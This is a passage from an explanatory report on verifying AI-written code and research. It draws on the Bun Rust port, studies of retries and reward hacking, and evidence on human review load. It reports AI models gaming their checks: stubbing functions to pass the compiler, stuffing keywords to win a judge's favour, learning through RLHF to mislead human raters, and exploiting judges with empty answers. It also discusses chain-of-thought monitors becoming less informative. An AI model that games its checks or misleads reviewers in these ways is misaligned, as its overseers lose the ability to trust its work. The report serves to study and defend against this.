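| Storing long file names | The port kept a placeholder of 64 for the size of each storage block | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and large projects crashed |

The crash in the last row also involved an old mistake in the Zig code, which could write one position past the end of a list, but only after storing far more names than any project was likely to have. The models carried this mistake into the port, and the placeholder made it reachable. The original was the specification for the port, so a reviewer looking for differences would have accepted any mistake that both versions shared.

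Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the faults people had noticed less than two months after the merge, when Bun hadn't yet made a stable release of the Rust version.

### What users and critics have found since

The first stable release, *Bun 1.4*, came out on 20 August 2026. Bun's team says it fixes more than 2,900 issues, counting all fixes since version 1.3. *Bun v1.4.1* fixed another 202, and *Bun v1.4.3* another 166. These totals don't separate faults caused by the translation from older bugs, so they can't be used to update the figure of 19. Some later regressions had other causes. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe two that first appeared in 1.4.1, one of which stopped programs using a popular web framework from loading.

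The best outside evidence for the port comes from Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun and had found two serious faults in the Zig version. In one, a program that repeatedly read the same stored file used more and more memory. It passed 900 MiB after about 96 readings on the Zig version, but stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096 readings on a preview of the Rust version. The other fault left programs unable to reach their database after the system had paused and restarted them, and Prisma could no longer reproduce it on the Rust version. Prisma chose the preview for its own product's public beta. It doesn't claim that the port is sound in general, and says people still need to review the translated code.

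Anthropic has also used the port in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. That is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses don't crash often, but weaker evidence about the rest.

Other reactions were hostile. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) reports that the day after the merge, someone pointed out that the code failed Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects certain illegal uses of memory. The blog post presents this as a sign that the team didn't know Rust's tools well. Sumner later said that Miri was checking a growing part of the code. Miri matters because about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines were in sections marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's responsibility for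 memory.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be enough to approve a million unreviewed lines of Rust. He is right that tests which missed a kind of fault in one version will probably miss it in the other, and the 19 regressions show that the suite had gaps. But during the port, the tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig one, and a suite that misses rare memory faults can still detect thousands of ordinary differences. The models had also reviewed the code, though Kelley evidently doesn't count that as review.

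Kelley also says Bun's team told him it wasn't testing the Zig version with generated inputs, but Sumner says the team did so around the clock. Neither offers records that would settle this. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model and Kelley's language lost a prominent user. Much of Kelley's post is about Sumner's conduct as a manager, which is irrelevant to whether the port works.

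The schedule suggests that much work remained after the tests passed. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists release dates that the team announced and missed, beginning with 7 July. The stable version arrived 98 days after an 11-day translation. The team also added many features in that time, so the delay doesn't measure how long it took to make the port reliable.

### Pipelines without an original to copy

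Unlike most new software, Bun had a complete program that already did what the new one should do and a large test suite that could run on both. Gergely thinks others can repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, very thorough tests and a willingness to spend a lot on models. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison, says the achievement is impressive even though the models had an original to compare against. He argues that AI can produce very complex software for anyone who can build a system to verify it. For new software, though, building that system may be the hardest part.

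When a program is ported, the original can supply the right answer for any input, including ones that no existing test covers. Bun's team used the original this way in October when they released a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, which finds certain errors in programs before they run. The port matched all 51,210 results in the official tests, but the team didn't consider that enough for such a complex program. They misconfigured 72 open-source projects to produce errors, then compared each error's file, line, column and code with the original checker's output.

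In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project in which sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, using existing compiler tests to check their work. The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini changed the check instead of fixing the bug. Using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference for correct behaviour, he had it compile most of the kernel's files and gave the new compiler the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, so different agents could look for different bugs. The finished compiler could build Linux, but its output was less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Tests that check only for correct results don't detect this inefficiency.

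In *Harness engineering*, also from February 2026, Ryan Lopopolo describes how a few OpenAI engineers had Codex build an internal product without writing any code by hand. They started from an empty repository, with no original program or existing tests to work from. When an agent failed, they asked what information, tool or rule it lacked. They also added automatic checks of the program's structure, with error messages that included instructions for fixing the violation.

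That project also shows how a pipeline can spread mistakes even when its instructions aren't faulty. Codex copied patterns it found in the existing code, including poor ones, so each bad example made others more likely. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Later they wrote down their principles and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes.

| Project | Reference for correct behaviour | Approximate size | Time |
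|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | The Zig program and its test suite | 1,000,000 lines | 11 days |
| Anthropic's C compiler | Existing compiler tests and GCC | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's internal product | None for the product as a whole | 1,000,000 lines | 5 months |

The table doesn't show how much time a reference saves, because the projects used different models and OpenAI's engineers also had to decide what their product should do. All three accounts come from employees of the company whose model did the work. Lopopolo reports how fast the team worked but not a defect rate, so his account gives less evidence than Sumner's of whether the checks caught enough.

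Bun has now moved closer to OpenAI's situation. Its Zig code can't define the right behaviour for features it never had, such as the browser automation added in version 1.4. According to Piirainen, Sumner said in August that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude", and more than 5,000 proposals were open at the time. The reviewers can still look for faults in each proposal, but someone has to decide what a new feature should do before they can tell whether it works as intended.

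## How retries and training weaken a check

During the Bun port, models kept changing their code until the compiler accepted it, and some passed by replacing functions with stubs. The compiler never became less strict, but the models had many chances to get past it. Most pipelines also send rejected work back to the author model for another attempt, so a catch rate measured on first attempts may be a poor guide to the work that eventually passes.

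An author model can try a task repeatedly, revise its work in response to a reviewer's comments, or be trained on the reviewer's verdicts. Retrying only selects from what the model would have produced anyway. Comments also reveal to the model what the reviewer notices. Training changes the model, so whatever passed will turn up more often in its later work.

### Trying until something passes

Suppose the author model can't do a task, so every attempt is wrong, and the check catches each wrong attempt with probability c. If the attempts are independent, the check rejects all n of them with probability cⁿ, so

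chance that it accepts a wrong attempt = 1 − cⁿ.

If a check independently catches each bad attempt with probability c = 0.8, the chance that at least one gets through is 20% after one attempt, 67% after five and 89% after ten. To keep that chance below 5% over ten attempts, the check would need a catch rate of about 99.5%.

In the example of 1,000 code changes, suppose the author model gets 800 right on every attempt and 200 wrong on every attempt, and can make up to ten attempts at each. The check still catches 80% of defects and rejects 10% of sound work.

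| Attempt | Sound changes accepted | Defective changes accepted | Residual defect rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 40 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 72 | 32 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 26 | 10.9% |
| 4 to 10 | 1 | 81 | 18.2% |

A change accepted on the first attempt has about a 5% chance of being defective. The chance is 78% for a change accepted on the third attempt, because nearly all the changes the model can get right have already passed. The reviewing system should therefore record how many attempts came before each acceptance. With no limit on attempts, every task would eventually have an accepted change, and 20% of those changes would be defective, the same as with no check.

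Real models often succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the formula for the residual defect rate applies with d = 1 − p, however many attempts the model makes. With the same check, an accepted attempt is right 98% of the time if p is 0.9, but only 33% of the time if p is 0.1. More attempts raise the chance that the model gets an answer accepted, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

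Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that retries can raise accuracy only up to a ceiling when the check passes some wrong answers. They studied two benchmarks of short programs whose tests cover only some of the required behaviour. Weaker models had higher false positive rates on these benchmarks, so no number of retries would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. The gap between automatic marking and marking by hand persisted however many solutions the models generated, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

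The 89% figure depends on the attempts being independent. The check from the first section always catches four kinds of fault and never catches the fifth. If the author model repeats the same mistake every time, and it is one of the four kinds, no retry will get past the check. If its mistakes vary at random among the five kinds, one attempt in five gets through on average, and the chance that at least one of ten does is again 89%.

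The blind spot does more damage once the author model has found it, because the check would accept all of the next ten attempts with the same fault. A check that misses faults at random would still reject about eight of them. An agent that keeps notes on what worked, or copies accepted code as Codex did in OpenAI's internal product, can therefore keep repeating a fault after one lucky acceptance.

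### Revising to satisfy the reviewer

A reviewer's comments can improve the work and weaken the check at the same time. Suppose a draft has five faults, each of a different kind, and the reviewer can't detect one of those kinds. The author model corrects the four faults named in the comments, and the reviewer approves the new draft. The draft is much better, but the approval gives no information about the remaining fault.

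The author model may also find an easier way to satisfy the reviewer than fixing the fault. If a reviewer objects that a claim lacks support, the model can add a caveat or delete the claim instead of running another experiment. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which probably made their papers more honest but didn't repair the research.

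*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of a system learning to score well with its reviewer. An optimizer repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise the scores a judge model gave that model's explanations. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimizer had every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. Scores rose, although the passage added nothing. The change broke no rule, so a monitor looking for forbidden actions would have missed it.

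The judge's own tuning went wrong in a similar way. Its developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset, but agreement on the full suite of 54 code repositories was 51.9%. If the subset was part of the suite and the judge still matched 80% of the labels there, it matched about 41% of the rest.

This is one team's account of its own system, and it doesn't compare work after one round of review with work after several. There is still little evidence on how often revision goes wrong. A team can test its own pipeline by giving the first and last drafts, unlabelled, to a reviewer whose comments the author model has never seen. If the original reviewer's rating has risen but the new reviewer sees no improvement, the author model has probably learned what the original reviewer rates highly.

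### Training on people's approval

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If the reward comes from a reviewer's verdict, the author model learns to produce whatever the reviewer accepts, correct or not.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in an early experiment with human reviewers. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's judgements, as with CriticGPT. In one task the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated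 the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups, while correctness barely improved.

Wen and colleagues also looked at the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. When training used a reward model built for the question-answering task, people's approval of these wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. When it used a reward model based on general preferences, approval rose from 47% to 70%. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

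The models were small and are now old, and people with more time would probably have caught more errors. The result still matters because nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs but did no better than chance on the errors in this experiment. Even so, a model that deliberately hides its faults is harder to check than one that makes mistakes, because it may adapt to whatever its reviewers look for.

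### Training for answers that a weaker checker can follow

Training can make work easier or harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a large model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

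Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover had to convince the verifier with a correct solution when playing a helpful role and a wrong one when playing a sneaky role. If the verifier rated a solution more convincing than the average for that problem, the prover gained the difference when the solution fitted its role and lost it otherwise. Any other solution scored −1.

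After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. The new verifier could therefore learn from wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers. The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, so the prover increasingly needed clear and correct steps to convince them.

People also found the helpful solutions easier to judge as the rounds went on, although the training had used only the small verifier. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the model had written at the start, and more of them were correct. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think their experiment may overstate the tax, because the model's working also had to serve as its explanation. A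 second model could instead rewrite difficult working as a readable solution.

The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training worked when the verifier was built with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to build the prover, and became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When both were built with equal computing power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

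The method also needs correct answers for the training problems. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, even with a wrong solution, but still used the correct answers to train the verifier. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifiers had become more robust. However, a small and flawed pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions. All these experiments used fairly easy problems with a single right answer. Nobody has tested whether producing readable solutions to such problems would lead to readable research papers, which have no answer key.

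### When the reviewer model supplies the reward

Developers now often use a reviewer model to supply the reward when no simple rule can grade an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such models sometimes accept answers with no content, even when given the correct answer for comparison. In the worst cases, they accepted up to 80% of these empty answers. Reviewer models trained to reject empty answers did much better.

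A weakness of this kind affects training only if the author model happens to produce an answer that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a small model would exploit first while it learned mathematics from a judge model's verdicts. For each kind of empty or irrelevant answer they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it could be expected to earn in each training step:

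exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × share of those that the judge accepts.

The model gave 256 answers per step. If 2% of them are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3 accepted answers per step. If another kind makes up only 0.5% of answers but passes 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The model is likely to exploit the first kind earlier, even though the judge is more likely to accept any given answer of the second kind.

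Across the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges, the model exploited its judge in 12. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the judge accepted that kind more readily than any other in only 6. Testing a judge alone therefore doesn't show which of its weaknesses matter most. A team also has to sample the author model to see what it tends to produce.

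Choosing a more accurate judge didn't prevent exploitation. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge graded only 93.3% correctly, but the model exploited it in just one of three runs. The more accurate judge was more willing to accept empty answers, which didn't show up in its accuracy on ordinary answers. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one kind of exploit, and each time the model found another kind.

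All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, partly because of how the training method calculates rewards. It compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces the ones that do better than the group. If q is the share that the judge accepts, the weight given to an accepted answer is

√[7(1−q) / 8q].

An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A single exploit therefore has a large effect on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also the problems where retries do the most harm.

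These experiments don't show how common exploitation is in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues first trained the model to produce more of the empty or irrelevant answers, because it had produced only 19 of them in 174,760 attempts. Without this extra training, runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps, though a longer run or a more inventive model might still find such answers.

### Keeping a check out of training

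Lyu and colleagues detected the exploitation with a separate checker that compared the answers with known solutions and didn't contribute to the reward. From the judge's scores alone, the exploited runs would have seemed to be going well. A held-out check is one whose results don't affect the author model's training or revisions. If the reward keeps rising while results on the held-out check stay flat or fall, the model is probably learning to satisfy the reviewer.

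A held-out check can detect a problem, but using it to correct the problem means it is no longer held out. Adding its verdict to the reward would be the most direct correction, but the author model would then start learning the check's weaknesses too. The check also loses some of its value even if a team uses it only to choose between models. Suppose it catches 80% of badly trained models, and a team responds to each rejection by training another model in the same way. If every run goes wrong, the chance that a bad model passes is 49% within three runs and 89% within ten, just as it would be for retries of a single answer with the same catch rate. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks had a mild form of this problem, because the researchers used them to choose which leading methods to test further.

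When a held-out check reveals a problem, the team should use the result to find and correct the cause, for example a judge that accepts empty answers. The team can then train again and confirm the result with a second check that played no part in the correction, because the model may have moved to another weakness, as in the four runs with a blocking rule. Since each correction needs a check that did not inform it, good held-out checks are in limited supply, and replacing them takes money and expert time.

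Some developers also avoid basing the reward on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of cheating that the finished work doesn't show. If the reward also depends on it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable while its behaviour stays the same.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, the models that score work during training, should not see the chain of thought. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include alignment tests kept out of training and efforts to detect whether models recognize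 them. Even a test kept out of training can mislead if the model recognizes it and behaves differently.

OpenAI has broken the guideline about graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. The accident still shows that someone has to verify that the check is separate from the reward, since it can become part of the reward without anyone intending it.

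The chain of thought may also become less informative even if graders never see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates how well monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour, during training and before release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better base models were more capable without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. A monitor that depends on it could therefore catch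 fewer faults in later models.

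## Deciding what people check and measuring what is missed

Most of the checks described so far still need a person to read the flags an agent raises, settle disputes between reviewers or judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Suppose a team's agents propose 50 changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours. Two people with three hours each could review 18 changes properly, or spend about seven minutes on each of the 50.

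Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the time reviewers have. This team needs 1,000 minutes a day and has 360. Six reviewers would be enough for now, but if the load grew by 30% a year, doubling their number would buy only 2.6 more years. Naito is concerned with patent offices, courts and journals, which can't easily control how much people submit, and proposes limiting how much enters review. A company can do this more easily, since it decides how many agents to run.

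### Reading everything, choosing by risk and sampling at random

Over 20 working days, the team receives 1,000 changes and has 120 hours to review them. Suppose 100 of the changes are defective, and a 20-minute review catches 80% of defects while a seven-minute review catches 35%. Suppose the team can also rank changes by risk, and the 360 it ranks riskiest include 70 of the defective ones. These rates are illustrative.

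| How the team spends 120 hours | Defective changes reviewed | Defective changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes, seven minutes each | 100 | 35 |
| 360 random changes, 20 minutes each | 36 | 29 |
| The 360 riskiest changes, 20 minutes each | 70 | 56 |
| The 300 riskiest and 60 random others, 20 minutes each | 68 | 54 |

Reading everything quickly beats reviewing a purely random selection if a seven-minute review catches more than 29% of defects. Whether it does depends on the kind of defect. Seven minutes may be enough to notice a wrong sign in a changed line, but probably not to find a function in another file that the change breaks. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

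Choosing by risk catches the most defects here because the assumed ranking is fairly good. A useless ranking would do no better than random selection. In Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit, says he would send changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure or shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that part of the code, regardless of who wrote them. A team could add signals from its own pipeline, such as whether a change passed only on the third attempt or whether the reviewer models disagreed about it.

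Choosing purely by risk produces no evidence about the changes nobody reads. The team would find 56 defects, all in changes it had ranked as risky, and might conclude that the ranking works. But it would find the same 56 whether the other 640 changes contained 30 defects or 300. If the team moved 60 reviews to randomly chosen low-risk changes, it would catch about two fewer defects a month, but it could estimate how many defects the rest contain and notice if the number rises. The selection also has to be unpredictable, or an author model could learn which changes people never read.

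The team has to estimate the defect rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's size to get the overall rate. Pooling the results would overstate it, because the team reviewed a larger share of the risky changes. In the mixed plan, 68 of the 360 reviewed changes are defective, or 19%, but the rate among all changes is 10%.

Bodkin and colleagues also recommend choosing some cases by warning signs and others at random for their comprehension audits, which test people's understanding of the work instead of the code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI. If they don't understand it well enough, any release that depends on the work has to wait. If people couldn't explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they couldn't explain 5% of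 it, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Random sampling reveals common problems well but finds few of the rare ones, so it can't replace choosing by risk.

### What happened to review when output doubled

The most detailed evidence on review load comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, each active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

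| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The share of changes with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were so many more changes overall that the number with a comment grew by about two-thirds, so people had not stopped reviewing. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of changes on which no person commented roughly quadrupled. Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

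The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss incidents, code that is hard to maintain and defects nobody has noticed. The data also don't distinguish between two possible explanations: the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the earlier human reviews may have caught so few serious defects that losing them did little harm.

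This was one company with generous access to AI tools, and it didn't assign them at random, so it is hard to say how much AI caused the rise in output. These limits don't affect the counts of what happened to review. Some open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little previous responsibility for the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers on leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew.

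A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, which runs events and publications for engineering managers, provides broader but weaker evidence. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review, so it benefits if human review looks overstretched. According to Kerner, 45% of the 377 respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Although 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed a closer look. The 82% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the 68% human coverage that He and colleagues found, because the survey collected impressions from people at many companies and the study counted reviews at one.

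### Human checking as a scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. When a task is cheap to automate but expensive to check, a company can profit by using unchecked work while other people bear part of the harm. They therefore expect the amount of trustworthy output to depend on how much people can verify, however much AI produces.

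Catalini and colleagues also expect human expertise to shrink just as it becomes more valuable, for two reasons. First, people learn to judge work partly by doing simpler versions of it, so a company that gives all its routine database changes to agents may, in ten years, have nobody who can review a difficult one. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. Second, experts write down what they know, and that becomes training data for their replacements, which they call the Codifier's Curse.

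This is a theoretical model, and its weakest assumption is that checking will remain expensive. According to the summary in MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), the argument is that biology fixes the time a person needs to check a piece of work. Biology limits a person's hours, but how much they can check in those hours depends largely on the form of the work. For example, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a person can check that statement quickly. Catalini and colleagues do call for more investment in verification tools. Writing down expertise also has benefits, since steering depends on it.

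The evidence for the loss of expertise is better. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly more efficient on average. Reviewers need to be able to read and debug code. But the developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. Catalini and colleagues think AI could also train experts faster through simulated practice, which is plausible, but a company would have to set aside time for it.

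### What people do when a machine has already checked

Human review is useful partly because a person might catch what a machine misses, but that benefit shrinks if people look less carefully because the machine has already checked. Fahn and Li, who write about incentives in organizations, mention evidence that this happens when an algorithm makes the first assessment, though they don't describe the experiments. They attribute the effect to careful reading seeming less worthwhile once something else has done the checking. Naito similarly argues that people are especially likely to miss rare errors because they check less when most of what they see is fine.

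He and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since silent approvals increased as AI review spread. But reviewers' workloads doubled over the same period, which could also explain the increase.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on a simpler kind of approval, the permission Claude Code can ask its user for before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

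Anthropic also gave the commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier decides what may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so they were less helpful where a second check was most needed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

These figures warrant caution because Anthropic published them to support making auto mode the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. A permission request is also much shorter than a code review, and people who see a request every minute or so may treat it as an interruption.

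In actual use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that the kind of question matters. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But reviewing a plan requires people to judge what they want, and a plan has more substance to disagree with. It may be better to ask a person for a few such judgements than for a hundred approvals.

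People may also check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They hope the prospect of an audit will have this effect, but don't want people who fail one to face disciplinary action or poor performance reviews. Fahn and Li suggest rewarding people who find errors, because people otherwise get more credit for visible output than for careful checking. A company can do both by giving credit for faults caught without punishing every miss, since punishment would give reviewers a reason to hide what they missed.

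### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

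Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, with new users approving each action and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because people who stop approving actions lose their usual chance to say no and have to interrupt instead. The Decoder, an AI news site, was more sceptical and described experienced users as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

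Neither figure shows whether experienced users catch more mistakes. When Claude classified a large sample of interruptions, it attributed 32% to users supplying technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. Turns without approvals may also contain more work, which would give users more to interrupt. Testing whether supervision has improved would require planting mistakes in the sessions and counting how many users noticed.

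### Planting faults in the review queue

Song's experiment measured reviewer models' catch rate directly by planting faults. A team can test its whole review process the same way, by adding a few known defects to the normal queue and counting how many get through. Whoever plants the defects has to keep a list of them and make sure none can reach users. Anthropic's experiment protected users by changing only what the testers saw.

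Suppose a team plants 40 faults in three months and its reviewers catch 28. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. This is precise enough to show that the process is not catching 95% of faults, but not to detect a fall from 75% to 70%. A random sample of ordinary work would give much less information about the catch rate. In Jarmak's example, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points.

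As with mutation testing, the result depends on which faults the team plants. The team's own past incidents are a good source, because those faults have already passed a real review. Reviewers may recognize an old fault, so it helps to put the same kind of mistake into different code. A reviewer should get credit only for naming the planted fault. The team should also include changes it knows to be sound, to measure false alarms.

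Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, though not where. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the measured catch rate could overstate what they would catch if the programme ended. If planting is permanent, however, the extra care is a lasting benefit of the process. Planted faults also give less experienced reviewers quick feedback on what they missed, which ordinary review rarely does.

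Chan and colleagues, whose proposals Bodkin and colleagues discuss, also recommend testing for deliberate sabotage. The team instructs an AI system to undermine the research, for example by corrupting an experiment, and sees whether normal oversight catches the attempt. This test is useful because a system trying to hide a fault may put it where accidental mistakes rarely occur.

The test should also check whether the reviewer's rejection stops the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it. If a reviewer rejects a planted fault but the system would have merged it anyway, the process as a whole has failed to catch that fault.

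### Reviewing accepted work again

Planted faults show how well reviewers catch known mistakes, but not how many defects remain in accepted work. To estimate that, the team can draw a random sample of accepted changes, remove the earlier verdicts and comments, and give the changes to someone who wasn't involved. Mixing them with new changes keeps that person from knowing which ones were already approved. The second review should be slower and more thorough than the first, and include running the code where possible, because repeating the first review would tend to miss the same defects.

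Suppose the second reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no defects. The residual defect rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance that all 300 would be sound is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of accepted changes are defective. For any clean sample, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 30 clean changes give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

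This limit depends on how reliable the inspection is. If the inspection catches only half of all defects, 300 clean results limit the defect rate to about 2%. If it can't detect a certain kind of defect at all, a sample of any size gives no information about that kind. The limit also applies only to the group the team sampled, so a clean sample of low-risk changes wouldn't show that the payment code is sound.

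Even a 1% defect rate among accepted changes could be too high. At 50 accepted changes a day and 250 working days a year, that rate would allow 125 defective changes a year. Reviewing 300 changes for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, so a team that checks three a day would need 100 working days. If the team switches to a new model for writing changes halfway through, the earlier results may no longer apply.

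If the reviewer finds three defects instead of none, the best estimate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Each defect is also an example of what the first review missed, and these examples may be more useful than the percentage.

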